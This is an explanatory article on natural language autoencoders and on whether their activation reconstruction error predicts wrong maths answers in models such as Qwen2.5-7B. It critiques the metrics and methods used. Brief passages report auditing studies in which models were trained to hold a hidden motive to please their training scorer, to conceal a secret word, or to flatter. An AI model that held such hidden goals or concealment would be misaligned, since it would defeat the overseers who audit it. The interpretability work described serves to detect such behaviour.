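# Activation reconstruction error and answer correctness in language models

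## How an activation is turned into text and back, and how the error is scored

Activation reconstruction error measures how much of a language model's internal state is lost when another model describes that state in words. The internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method for turning one such list into a short English text and then rebuilding the list from the text alone. The rebuilt numbers never quite match the originals, and the reconstruction error is the size of the mismatch.

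That error may also indicate whether the model's answer is correct. In the blog post *NLA Thought Anchors* (2026), Realmbird applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model solving grade-school maths problems and found that reconstructions of the internal states were about 30% worse when the answer was wrong. Such a signal would be useful because anyone with access to the model's internals could compute it without knowing the right answer. People also use these text explanations to find out why a model went wrong, and if the explanations lose more of the internal state in those cases, they are least reliable when people most need them.

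### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update for each token from its current list and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's list. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. An activation is the content of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. It can be treated as a vector, which has a direction and a length in a space of many dimensions.

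Realmbird's experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model produces one activation per token at each of its 28 layers, so a 200-token passage produces 5,600 activations. Each activation is a vector of 3,584 numbers and depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. An activation taken just before the model writes its answer therefore reflects what the model has computed up to that point, while one taken on the first digit of the answer also reflects that digit.

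### From vector to text to vector

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted intermediate code, which in an NLA is ordinary text. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the arrangement as three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation.

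The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model, so it takes tokens as input rather than bare vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation and a placeholder where the activation should go. The software rescales the activation to a fixed length and substitutes it for the placeholder's embedding. For the open models, this length is far above that of a typical embedding, and the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question works reasonably well. They suspect, though they have not studied it closely, that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little change until it reaches layers whose weights can use it.

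The verbalizer then generates text one token at a time until it has written four or five short snippets. It samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities (a temperature of 1), so the same activation gives a different explanation on every run. It works only from the activation, without the text that the target model was processing or the output that followed.

The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target model. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to that depth. It receives the explanation inside another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to summarize, and processes that prompt up to its last token. The activation at that token can't be used directly as the reconstruction. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it comes from a model that has just processed a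 description, while activations from a model that has just processed the original text lie in a different region of the same space. A learned affine map from the first region to the second multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector to produce the rebuilt activation.

### Training the pair

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that plain copies of the target model would not train stably as the verbalizer and reconstructor. The verbalizer had never received a layer-20 activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. They therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage up to the cut. They asked Claude for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token, so each summary was a guess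 at what such a model might be processing. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

The warm start alone typically brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time. Joint training then raises it further. At each step, the software draws a batch of activations, samples explanations for them, rebuilds the activations from the explanations and measures the errors. It updates the reconstructor by ordinary regression, changing the weights slightly so that the output for each explanation moves closer to the original activation.

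The verbalizer cannot learn this way, because its weights affect the error only by changing which words it is likely to sample, and one cannot differentiate through random sampling. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. For the open models, the algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of explanations for the same activation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) repeated the procedure on the newer Qwen3-8B at layer 24, using 500 rounds with 256 activations each and eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations in all.

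Training includes two further adjustments. The first is a penalty when the verbalizer's word probabilities drift from what they were after the warm start, which keeps the text in readable English. The second is a logarithmic transformation of the reward, meant to limit the effect of a few huge errors in the Gemma 27B model. The authors now think it may be better to leave the transformation out, because they rescale every activation before computing errors and the huge errors no longer occur.

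FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs with final FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma 27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

The objective compares one vector with another, so it does not reward explanations for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that it does not require an explanation to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE went up. The finished NLAs produce English because they started from English and the penalty keeps them near it, but their explanations still include false statements about the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds that the score involves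 a single target, so training does not test whether an explanation fits its own activation better than a slightly different explanation would.

The training objective has even less to do with whether the target model's answers are correct. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled the web pages and documents that language models are pretrained on, and most such text contains no question to answer. If activations from wrong answers do have higher reconstruction error, the gap would have to be a side effect of some other property of those activations, since nobody trained the NLA to produce it.

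Anyone can repeat such measurements on open models. Alongside the paper, kitft posted four trained NLAs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in the collection *NLA Models*.

| Target model | Layer | Verbalizer (parameters) | Reconstructor (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 | 8 billion | 5 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 27 billion | 19 billion |
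| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71 billion | 47 billion |

The reconstructors are smaller because they lack the upper layers. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, runs the NLAs for Gemma 27B and Llama, so researchers can query those two without their own hardware. The Qwen pair, which Realmbird used, was trained on half web text and half real conversations with chatbots, a different mix from that of the Claude NLAs. It reaches an FVE of 0.752 on that training data, according to kitft's model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

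### The error and its scale

Write h for the original activation, z for an explanation sampled from the verbalizer, and ĥ for the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. The training loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ, averaged over activations and over sampled explanations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both vectors have length 1 when the comparison takes place. That makes the error a function of a single quantity, the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying out the square gives

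‖h − ĥ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖ĥ‖² − 2 h·ĥ = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(h, ĥ) = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine. Realmbird's experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the public data from it allow a check. One row lists a cosine of 0.650093 and an error of 0.699815, and 2 × (1 − 0.650093) is 0.699814. In terms of angle, the rebuilt vector pointed about 49 degrees away from the original.

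*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gets the same numbers in a slightly different way. It rescales each vector to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and then takes the mean squared difference per dimension. The factors of d from these two steps cancel, so leaving out one step would badly distort the error. For example, averaging over 3,584 dimensions with vectors of length 1 would turn an error of 0.7 into about 0.0002.

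A perfect reconstruction scores 0. The zero vector, which is equivalent to making no guess, scores 1 if left at length zero. A vector of length 1 scores 2 if it is at right angles to the original and 4 if it points in the opposite direction. An error of 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, so a reconstruction at a wider angle scores worse than no guess. Errors on single sentences in the GSM8K data range from 0.13 to 2.4. Those above 2 come from reconstructed vectors at slightly more than 90 degrees to the original.

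Because the error is a linear function of the cosine, a mean error can be converted into a mean cosine without the individual scores. Percentage changes in the two differ, however. If the mean cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a drop of a third, the mean error rises from 0.8 to 1.2, an increase of half. A statement that some activations rebuild "30% worse" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which of the two changed by 30%.

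Rescaling also removes differences in length between activations, so the score measures only direction, as Denamganaï points out. This may matter little in practice. Kameshr, a developer who trained a low-budget NLA for layer 20 of the same Qwen model, found that changing the length of the input vectors had no effect. Still, if right and wrong answers differed mainly in the length of their activations, this error would not reflect the difference.

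### The constant baseline

An error of 0.7 sounds mediocre, but whether it is depends on how hard the activations were to guess. Activations of one model are far from evenly spread over all directions. They share a large common component, and a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the average activation can already come close. This predictor is the constant baseline, and FVE measures improvement over it:

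FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. With every h scaled to length 1, the denominator has a simple form. Let m be the length of h̄. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when the activations nearly all point the same way. Multiplying out the square again, the baseline's error comes to 1 − m². Take m = 0.7 as an invented but convenient value. The baseline then scores 0.51, and an NLA with an average error of 0.13 has an FVE of about 0.75.

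FVE can fall below zero because a specific wrong guess can have a larger squared error than the baseline, which always guesses the mean activation. Suppose a reconstructor always returned a realistic activation from an unrelated passage. The average squared distance between two independently drawn activations is 2(1 − m²), twice the baseline's error, so the FVE would be −1.

The FVE depends slightly on whether the average h̄ is rescaled, and much more on which activations are averaged. h̄ is shorter than the activations it averages. Stretching it back to length 1 makes it a worse predictor, with an error of 2(1 − m), or 0.6 in the example, and raises the same NLA's score from 0.75 to 0.78. On varied text, the average predicts individual activations poorly and is easy to beat. But if every activation comes from the same marker token at the end of a maths solution, the activations closely resemble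 their average, and m might be 0.95. The baseline's error then falls to about 0.10, and an NLA whose error is still 0.13 has an FVE of about −0.33, even though its reconstructions are exactly as close to the originals as before.

FVEs from two collections of activations are therefore comparable only if both use the same average and spread. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on retrained versions of the target models, they computed both quantities once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and kept them fixed throughout. A comparison of right and wrong answers also needs a shared average and spread. With separate averages, each group would be measured against a different baseline, and the baseline would be weaker for the group whose activations were more scattered.

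### What else moves the score

Each released NLA is trained on activations from one layer, and its error measures only how well it reconstructs them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deliberately gave a Claude model a hidden motive to please the system that scored its training. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive. Those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though they mentioned particular habits that followed from it. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing studied models trained to conceal a secret word and found that, for six of the words, their layer-24 NLA's explanations named the secret more reliably when they gave it activations from earlier layers. Both findings concern the content of explanations rather than the error, but the error has the same limitation, since a mistake in a calculation at layer 12 may not affect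 how well an NLA reconstructs layer 20's activations.

An activation's position in the text matters at least as much. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA variant whose verbalizer took the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Much of an activation can evidently be predicted from the few words just before it. An activation after stock phrasing should therefore be easy to reconstruct, whatever the model has or hasn't worked out. Realmbird also found that explanations contained the model's final answer more often the closer the position was to that answer. Reconstruction errors for right and wrong answers can be meaningfully compared only if the activations come from the same point in the solution.

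The score also depends on which explanation is sampled. Changes in wording alone have little effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, FVE dropped only slightly. But two explanations sampled for the same activation also mention different things and invent different details, so a score based on one explanation is noisy. The GSM8K data therefore contain 40 explanations for each problem, sampled at a slightly lower temperature of 0.7.

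The same data also show how much the error depends on the amount of text given to the reconstructor. Realmbird split every explanation into sentences and scored each one separately. The row with an error of 0.700 is the opening sentence of an explanation, which says only that the text is a structured maths problem. The second sentence of that explanation has an error of 0.627. The third, which describes the final token and the digit that should follow, has an error of 0.331. All three sentences describe the same activation, and the model had answered correctly. In the next six explanations of that activation, the opening sentences have errors between 0.74 and 0.84, so the third sentence's low error is due more to its subject than to chance wording.

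The reconstructor was trained on whole explanations, so a single sentence is an unusual input and will probably tend to produce a higher error than the full text. Averaging the sentence errors also gives a general remark about format the same weight as the sentence that identifies the answer. A change in the mix of sentences could therefore shift the average even if the complete explanations reconstructed the activation equally well.

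## The comparison of right and wrong answers on GSM8K

Christopher Kinoshita, who posts as Realmbird, ran the experiment in *NLA Thought Anchors*. It follows an earlier post, *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench*, about versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to have hidden habits such as flattery. In that project Kinoshita deleted words from the explanations one at a time, measured how the reconstruction error changed, and suggested trying something similar on maths problems. A maths problem has a numerical answer, which a program can check and also look for in the explanation.

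Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a solution to each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. For each solution, Kinoshita recorded the layer-20 activation at the border token, which is the "####" marker before the final answer, and at the answer token, which is the first digit after it. The verbalizer then wrote 40 explanations of each activation, or 52,760 for each position. The explanations average about three sentences, and scoring every sentence separately produced roughly 175,000 scores for the border token and 162,316 for the answer token.

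### The problems and their labels

GSM8K is a standard test of arithmetic reasoning from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes it as 8,500 word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out that she baked 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, that this is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and that each person gets 96 / 16 = 6.

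The reference solutions contain this working, then the marker, then the answer alone. If Qwen's solutions had the same form, the last calculation had usually already put the answer in the text by the time the model reached the border token. *CODI* (2025) shows why this matters. It trains models to reason in vectors instead of written steps, and its training copies the activation just before the answer from a model that has written out its working. The training examples leave out the last written step because otherwise that activation could just carry over the step's result. With the last step left in, a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

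Kinoshita's border-token activations probably come from a point where the model has finished its calculation and is about to repeat the result. In a wrong solution, the mistake may lie several lines back. As Cobbe and colleagues observe, a solution rarely recovers from a mistake, since the model continues from its own error. The comparison therefore covers the states that follow good and bad working, but not the moment when a mistake occurs.

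The labels depend only on the final number, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as right if it ends on the correct answer. Cobbe and colleagues also estimate that just under 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them, which would be up to about 26 of the 1,319 test problems. These could still make up a noticeable share of the wrong answers.

Kinoshita's post and the card for the published data, both titled *NLA Thought Anchors*, identify different datasets. The post links to GSM8k-Aug, which *CODI* describes as the GSM8K training set expanded to 385,000 examples with the help of GPT-4, with the working reduced to bare equations. The card names the GSM8K test set, and the data match that description. There are 1,319 problems, numbered by their place in the test set, and the reference solution shown is in full sentences. The link may have come from Kinoshita's earlier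 series of posts about CODI. Most likely the problems are the ordinary test problems and the link points to a repackaged copy.

### The gap at the border token

The *NLA Thought Anchors* card gives the mean cosine between the rebuilt and original activations at the border token as 0.604 for right answers and 0.416 for wrong ones. The squared error is 2(1 − cosine), so the mean errors are 0.792 for right answers and 1.168 for wrong ones.

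| Border token | Right answers | Wrong answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.604 | 0.416 | 31% lower |
| Mean squared error | 0.792 | 1.168 | 47% higher |
| Angle with that cosine | 53° | 65° | 12° wider |

The post's statement that activations from wrong answers reconstruct "~30% worse" seems to refer to the drop in cosine similarity. The gap between right and wrong answers is 1.5 times as large when measured by squared error, which the NLA is trained to minimize.

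A typical sentence about a wrong answer led to a reconstruction with an error of 1.168, which is worse than the 1.0 that a vector of zeros would get. The constant baseline has an error of 1 − m², where m is the length of the average activation, so its error is at most 1.0. The fraction of variance explained is therefore negative for these sentences, whatever the value of m.

The right answers may not do much better by that standard. Their error of 0.792 is lower than the baseline's only if m is below about 0.46. All the border-token activations come from the same marker at the same stage of a maths solution, so they are probably so similar that m is well above 0.46. The card gives no baseline figure, but anyone could compute one from the activations Kinoshita has published.

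Much of the poor performance on both right and wrong answers must come from scoring single sentences, since this NLA does far better on its own training data, where the reconstructor receives whole explanations. The GSM8K means also appear to be averages over all sentence rows, so a ten-sentence explanation would count ten times as much as a one-sentence explanation. If wrong answers produce more of the very long explanations, and those also score worst, this averaging would exaggerate the gap between right and wrong answers. Nobody has published the same comparison with complete explanations, so the size of the gap under the conditions the NLA was trained for is unknown.

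Chance is a less serious worry, although the post gives no significance test in its text. The dataset marks every problem as right or wrong, but neither the post nor the card gives the total for each group. A 90% success rate, which is plausible for this model, would mean 132 wrong answers. The relevant sample size is the number of problems, since 40 explanations of one activation are repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose the average cosine varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is generous because even the values for individual sentences in the answer-token data lie between −0.2 and 0.94. With 132 wrong answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.028, and the observed difference of 0.188 is nearly seven times that. Chance would be a plausible explanation for a difference this large only if there were very few wrong answers.

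However, the two means don't show how much the groups overlap. The mean of about 0.416 for wrong answers could arise because every wrong answer reconstructs somewhat worse than a typical right one, or because about 30% of the sentences for wrong answers have a cosine near zero while the rest score as well as those for right answers. These two cases would need quite different explanations.

The card lists both means for the answer token as "TBD". According to the post, single-sentence errors vary over a wider range when the model was wrong, and the difference between right and wrong answers is more noticeable at the answer token than at the border token. That suggests the gap isn't limited to the border token, but the only published averages are for that token.

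### Whether the explanation contains the answer

Kinoshita originally wanted to know how often an explanation mentions the model's final answer. Kinoshita first used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The answer appeared so rarely that Kinoshita suspected an error and moved the extraction point to the end of the solution. Explanations mentioned the answer more often as the extraction point got closer to it. In a comment on another post, Realmbird adds that explanations of the answer token contain the answer more often than those of the border token.

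At both positions, the explanation contained the model's final answer more often when that answer was correct. Kinoshita calls the difference significant and takes it as support for an earlier finding by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that explanations contain the model's upcoming answer more often than chance, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The verbalizer has different information available at the two positions. According to the card, the numeric answer is already in the text at the answer token, but strictly this is true only for one-digit answers. At the first digit of 616, the model has written only the 6. In either case, the explanation can get at least the first digit from the text already written, so correct mentions should be more frequent at the answer token.

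The counting method also inflates the rates. The card's sample rows cover seven explanations of one problem, about bolts of fabric, which the model correctly answered with 3. The program flags six of the seven as containing the answer. In two of these, the 3 appears only in an invented sum, such as 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and the explanation goes on to suggest other numbers as the answer. The program evidently looks for the number anywhere in the explanation. Small numbers will match by accident much more often than large ones, so if the problems that Qwen got wrong tend to have larger answers, the counting method would account for some of the difference between right and wrong answers.

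A deletion experiment gives better evidence about what the final answer contributes to the reconstruction. Kinoshita removed every instance of the answer from the explanations, rebuilt the activations from the remaining text, and compared the errors before and after. The deletion increased the error at the border token more when the model had been right than when it had been wrong, but the increase at the answer token was about the same in both groups.

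The number in the explanation may correspond to something substantial in the activation just before a right answer, and to less just before a wrong one. The difference could also arise because explanations for wrong answers contain the final answer less often, so there is less to delete, and an average over all explanations would show a smaller effect even if each deletion did equal harm. But the answer is also rarer in the wrong group at the answer token, where the effects were equal, so rarity is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The post doesn't make clear whether the deleted number in the wrong group was the model's answer or the correct one, and the first interpretation depends on which it was.

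Kinoshita recommends taking the activation at the border token if the answer should count for as much as possible in the reconstruction, and at the answer token if we don't know whether the model is right, because the number's contribution is more consistent there.

### Which sentences matter

The study's title refers to a method for finding the important sentences in a model's reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and called the sentences that steer everything after them "thought anchors". They first interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. By that test, the calculations mattered most. But the test can miss the importance of a sentence that sets up a line of reasoning, because the model may have to answer many sentences before that reasoning reaches its result.

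Their alternative is to rewrite the past. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they keep the text before it and let the model continue from there 100 times, with a newly sampled sentence in place of S. They also sample 100 continuations with S kept. From the first set they discard the cases where the new sentence means much the same as S, judging by an embedding model, which converts sentences into vectors so that similar meanings have a high cosine. Then they compare the final answers:

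importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a dissimilar sentence) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time with S and 50% without it, the importance is about 0.51. If the success rate without S is instead 85%, the importance is about 0.01.

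In their summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar describe a model that has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, overlooking that the four-bit form of 6 starts with a zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposes converting the number to decimal instead. That sentence contains no calculation, but when a different thought replaces it, the model typically gets the answer wrong. Across the 20 reasoning traces in the paper, half of them right and half wrong, sentences that make plans or express doubt likewise scored higher than those that compute.

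Kinoshita applied the method to the verbalizer's explanations instead of the target model's reasoning, and used 40 samples instead of 100. The outcome also changed to whether the explanation contains a particular number, either the correct answer or the one Qwen gave. High importance therefore shows that a sentence affects what the verbalizer writes afterwards, but not that anything in Qwen's solution depended on it.

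The first sentence of an explanation mattered most, both for whether the answer appeared and for the reconstruction error. For wrong answers, however, the last sentence had the most influence on whether the explanation contained the model's own answer. The post's list of key findings reports that importance was spread more evenly across sentences for wrong answers, but its discussion of the charts reports this for right answers. That finding is best set aside until someone recomputes it.

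The sampling is also unclear, because the post describes 40 rollouts per sentence and the card describes 40 complete explanations per problem. If the importance scores come from comparing complete explanations, those with and without a given sentence may also differ in their other sentences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one replacement. The card includes code for another "anchor score", which involves no replacement. It measures how typical a sentence is by how close it lies to the average of all the sentences sampled for the same problem.

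The cutoff for similar sentences is another weak point. Kinoshita used a cosine of 0.8, which Bogdan and colleagues had used to match sentences because it was the median in their data. But explanations of maths activations are far more repetitive than chains of reasoning. All seven samples on the card open with some variant of "structured math format". Kinoshita lists trying other thresholds as a next step.

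Replaced content can also return later in the same text. *Thought Branches* (2025) handles this by measuring a sentence's importance only when its content is absent from the whole trace. Explanations that offer several candidate answers in successive sentences seem especially prone to this problem, and Kinoshita reports only the simpler measure.

Kinoshita sorted sentences into four groups by their importance for producing the final answer, and the groups with higher importance had lower reconstruction errors. Kinoshita therefore suggests that training encourages the verbalizer to include the answer, since the answer helps the reconstructor.

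The sample rows on the card suggest that sentence type could explain some of this pattern. Of the 22 sentences, the seven openers describe only the format of the problem and never contain the answer. Their mean cosine is 0.61, compared with 0.80 for the other 15. Among those 15, the eight that contain the number 3 average 0.803 and the seven that don't average 0.790. On this problem, sentences about the end of the solution reconstruct well whether or not they include the correct number. These rows cover a single problem at the answer token, far too little to overturn a pattern across the whole test set, but a proper analysis would compare only sentences in the same place in the explanation. The openers also don't fit the overall pattern well, since the post ranks first sentences as the most important but these have the highest errors.

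### Broken explanations

Kinoshita found that the verbalizer produced text unrelated to a maths solution for some activations, but only when Qwen had answered incorrectly. This is the most striking difference between right and wrong answers, and it is visible without any scoring. The examples in the post include blocks of emoji, a repeated fragment of code for a ticked box, a looping phrase, and passages in the style of Wikipedia or a web forum.

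This is stronger evidence than it may first appear. If about nine in ten answers were right, and broken explanations were equally common among right and wrong answers, about nine in ten broken explanations would have come from right answers, but none did. The text of the post doesn't say how many broken explanations there were, so we can't tell how much they contribute to the correctness gap.

Even the coherent explanations are often wrong about the content. The verbalizer described the fabric problem as being about boxes, sets and geometric shapes, and made up sums such as 8 + 2 = 10. It correctly described the text as the end of a solution with a number coming next, and in some samples it gave the right number. The difference between the groups therefore comes from a few explanations that fail to identify even the kind of text, which the others at least get right.

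Explanations also varied more in length when the answer was wrong. Kinoshita thinks this may reflect uncertainty in the model. It may equally be another effect of the broken explanations, because text that loops or drifts into an encyclopedia article is likely to be unusually long or short. Removing the broken explanations and measuring the lengths again would show whether they account for the difference.

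Kinoshita also asks whether the incoherent output would occur with larger NLAs, since a 7-billion-parameter verbalizer may break down on unusual inputs that a larger one could handle. Nobody appears to have published a replication on this or any other model, although one reader commented that they planned to test NLAs on smaller models. The original run took about a day on two consumer graphics cards. Several of the missing figures could be calculated from the published rows without a new run: the number of wrong answers, the means at the answer token and the overlap between the groups.

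## Reconstruction on maths problems answered without written working

In the GSM8K experiment, the answer in an explanation could have come from the working that the model had already written. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test in which models had to answer competition problems immediately, without written working, so any calculation had to happen inside the network. Greenblatt's finding about upcoming answers, which Kinoshita cited, came from a shorter test in May 2026. In the longer study, Hu and Greenblatt looked for the reasoning behind the answer and measured how well the NLAs reconstructed the activations. Bazzani and Mossing later adapted the test to the MATH benchmark and their own NLA.

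### The problems and the models

The problems come from a set of 907 that Greenblatt had used before, about 600 from US middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. The prompt included ten of them as examples, to show the model that it should reply with only the answer. It then stated the new problem five times, which improved accuracy a little.

Hu and Greenblatt used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and took each activation at the last token before the answer. Most of the relevant reasoning seems to happen at that token. When they blocked its access to everything the later layers had computed at the tokens between the problem and the answer, the effect was fairly small.

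Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. A model that fails this often may be guessing, which would leave no reasoning for an explanation to describe. Hu and Greenblatt therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, which Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that a typical entrant in the AIME, a selective US contest, could solve within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right, and Qwen got 39.

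### Reconstruction against a constant

Hu and Greenblatt's first test compares each NLA with the constant baseline, using the average activation rescaled to length 1. They report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the FVE, so a score above 1 is worse than the constant. The average cosine between this constant and the activations equals m, the length of the average activation before rescaling. An NLA beats the constant only if its average cosine is higher than m.

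The NLAs for Gemma and Llama passed this test across the maths problems, but Qwen's failed it, even at layer 20, the layer it was trained on. These activations all come from the same position in very similar prompts, so the constant is much harder to beat here than on the NLA's training data.

An NLA can have a higher error than a constant prediction and still use its input. As a control, Hu and Greenblatt scored reconstructions against activations from other problems. For a perfect NLA, they give reference values just above 1 and just below 2, which are consistent with comparisons against the average reconstruction and the reconstruction of one other problem, respectively. For one other problem, the expected score is 2(1 − m²) / 2(1 − m) = 1 + m, which is just below 2 when m is just below 1. For all three models, the matching reconstruction had a lower error than either control, so even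 Qwen's NLA captures some information about which problem the model was given.

A commenter on the post suggested that Qwen's activations might reconstruct badly because the problems were too hard for it. A follow-up chart covers only the 39 easy problems that Qwen got right. Of those reconstructions, 29 still failed to beat the constant, so difficulty alone can't explain the failure.

The reader also proposed correcting for a shared bias. If every reconstruction misses in the same direction, the NLA may capture the differences between problems correctly and still have a large error. The correction shifts each reconstruction by the average miss:

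corrected ĥ = unit(ĥ − average of ĥ + average of h)

where "unit" means rescaling to length 1. After this shift, more than three quarters of Qwen's activations reconstructed better than the constant. Estimating the shift from only half of the problems gave nearly the same result, so it isn't an artefact of fitting the correction to the problems that it then improves. A more ambitious version, which searched for the best possible vector to add, did overfit. With a vector tuned on 122 problems and applied to the one left out, the average FVU was 2.05.

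Much of the Qwen NLA's error on these problems is therefore a displacement that is the same for every problem. Kinoshita used the same NLA on the GSM8K activations, so a similar displacement may well raise the errors there, for both right and wrong answers. Applying the correction to Kinoshita's data would take little work and would show how much of the correctness gap remains.

### Changing one number

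One problem asks how many whole cans of tomato soup a dollar will buy at 24 cents a can, and the answer is four. Hu and Greenblatt varied only the price, so that the answer changed. They then repeated the comparison within this family of problems, using the family's own average as the constant.

All three NLAs did worse than the constant. This is a strict test, because activations that differ only through one number lie close together, and an NLA can capture a difference smaller than its own error. Comparing an activation's own reconstruction with reconstructions from other prices, and with the average of them all, is more informative. Gemma's NLA, which had the lowest error of the three, clearly did better with the activation's own reconstruction. Llama's also did better with it than with one from another price, but hardly better than with the average. For Qwen, the three errors were about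 the same, so swapping explanations between prices would have made almost no difference to its score.

Yet the one Qwen explanation shown for the original problem contains the relevant numbers, mentioning 24 in connection with currency and listing 4, 8 and 5 as likely next tokens. If that sample is typical, a number can appear in the text without bringing the reconstruction measurably closer to the activation. Denamganaï found a similar weakness in a test on conversations. Reconstructions from true explanations were more accurate than those from versions with one false claim only 60% of the time.

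This limits what we can learn about an answer from Qwen's reconstruction error. Suppose the model is about to answer 5 when the correct number is 4. If the error is the same whichever number the activation represents, it can't show that 5 is wrong. The error might still be higher on average for wrong answers, but only because they tend to differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem or whether the verbalizer recognizes the text as maths. Gemma's NLA does capture the number, but that isn't enough to identify wrong answers either, since it may reconstruct a wrong number just as accurately as a right one.

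A single family of soup problems is weak evidence, and the GSM8K results suggest that numbers in the explanation do affect the reconstructions from Qwen's NLA at least sometimes. When Kinoshita deleted the answer from explanations, the reconstruction error went up. But in the GSM8K tests the model had usually written the answer already, and a number in the recent text probably makes up more of the activation than one the model is still computing.

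### Explanations written without the activation

Hu and Greenblatt also tested how much the reconstruction depends on access to the activation. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten real explanations and had it invent one for a new problem from the problem statement alone. A single invented explanation usually had a higher reconstruction error than the verbalizer's explanation, but the best of ten could match it.

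The result shows that a writer with no access to the target model can produce text that reaches the same reconstruction error. It doesn't show that the verbalizer contributes nothing, because picking the best of ten gives Sonnet an advantage. A writer without access can describe the problem and guess at a solution, but can identify what went wrong in the target model's calculation only by luck. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has captured the model's own reasoning, and the problem statement is the same whether the model answers correctly or not.

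Hu and Greenblatt did not publish a comparison of reconstruction error between right and wrong answers for Gemma or Llama. For Qwen, there is only the follow-up chart of the 39 right answers, and none of the 84 wrong ones. Their study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the gap on GSM8K. Gemma would be the best candidate for a second measurement, because its NLA registers the changed number and its 45 right and 78 wrong answers are reasonably sized groups.

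### What the explanations contained

The text of the explanations did differ between right and wrong answers. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every explanation, and Hu and Greenblatt took the median grade. An explanation "mentions" the model's output if the number appears anywhere as a possible answer. It "singles out" the output if a reader could tell with reasonable confidence which number the model will give. Many explanations end in a list of candidates, such as "4" or "41" or "4, or 4", so an explanation can mention the output without singling it out.

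| 123 easiest problems | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 45 | 78 | 45 | 78 |
| Output mentioned | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Output singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
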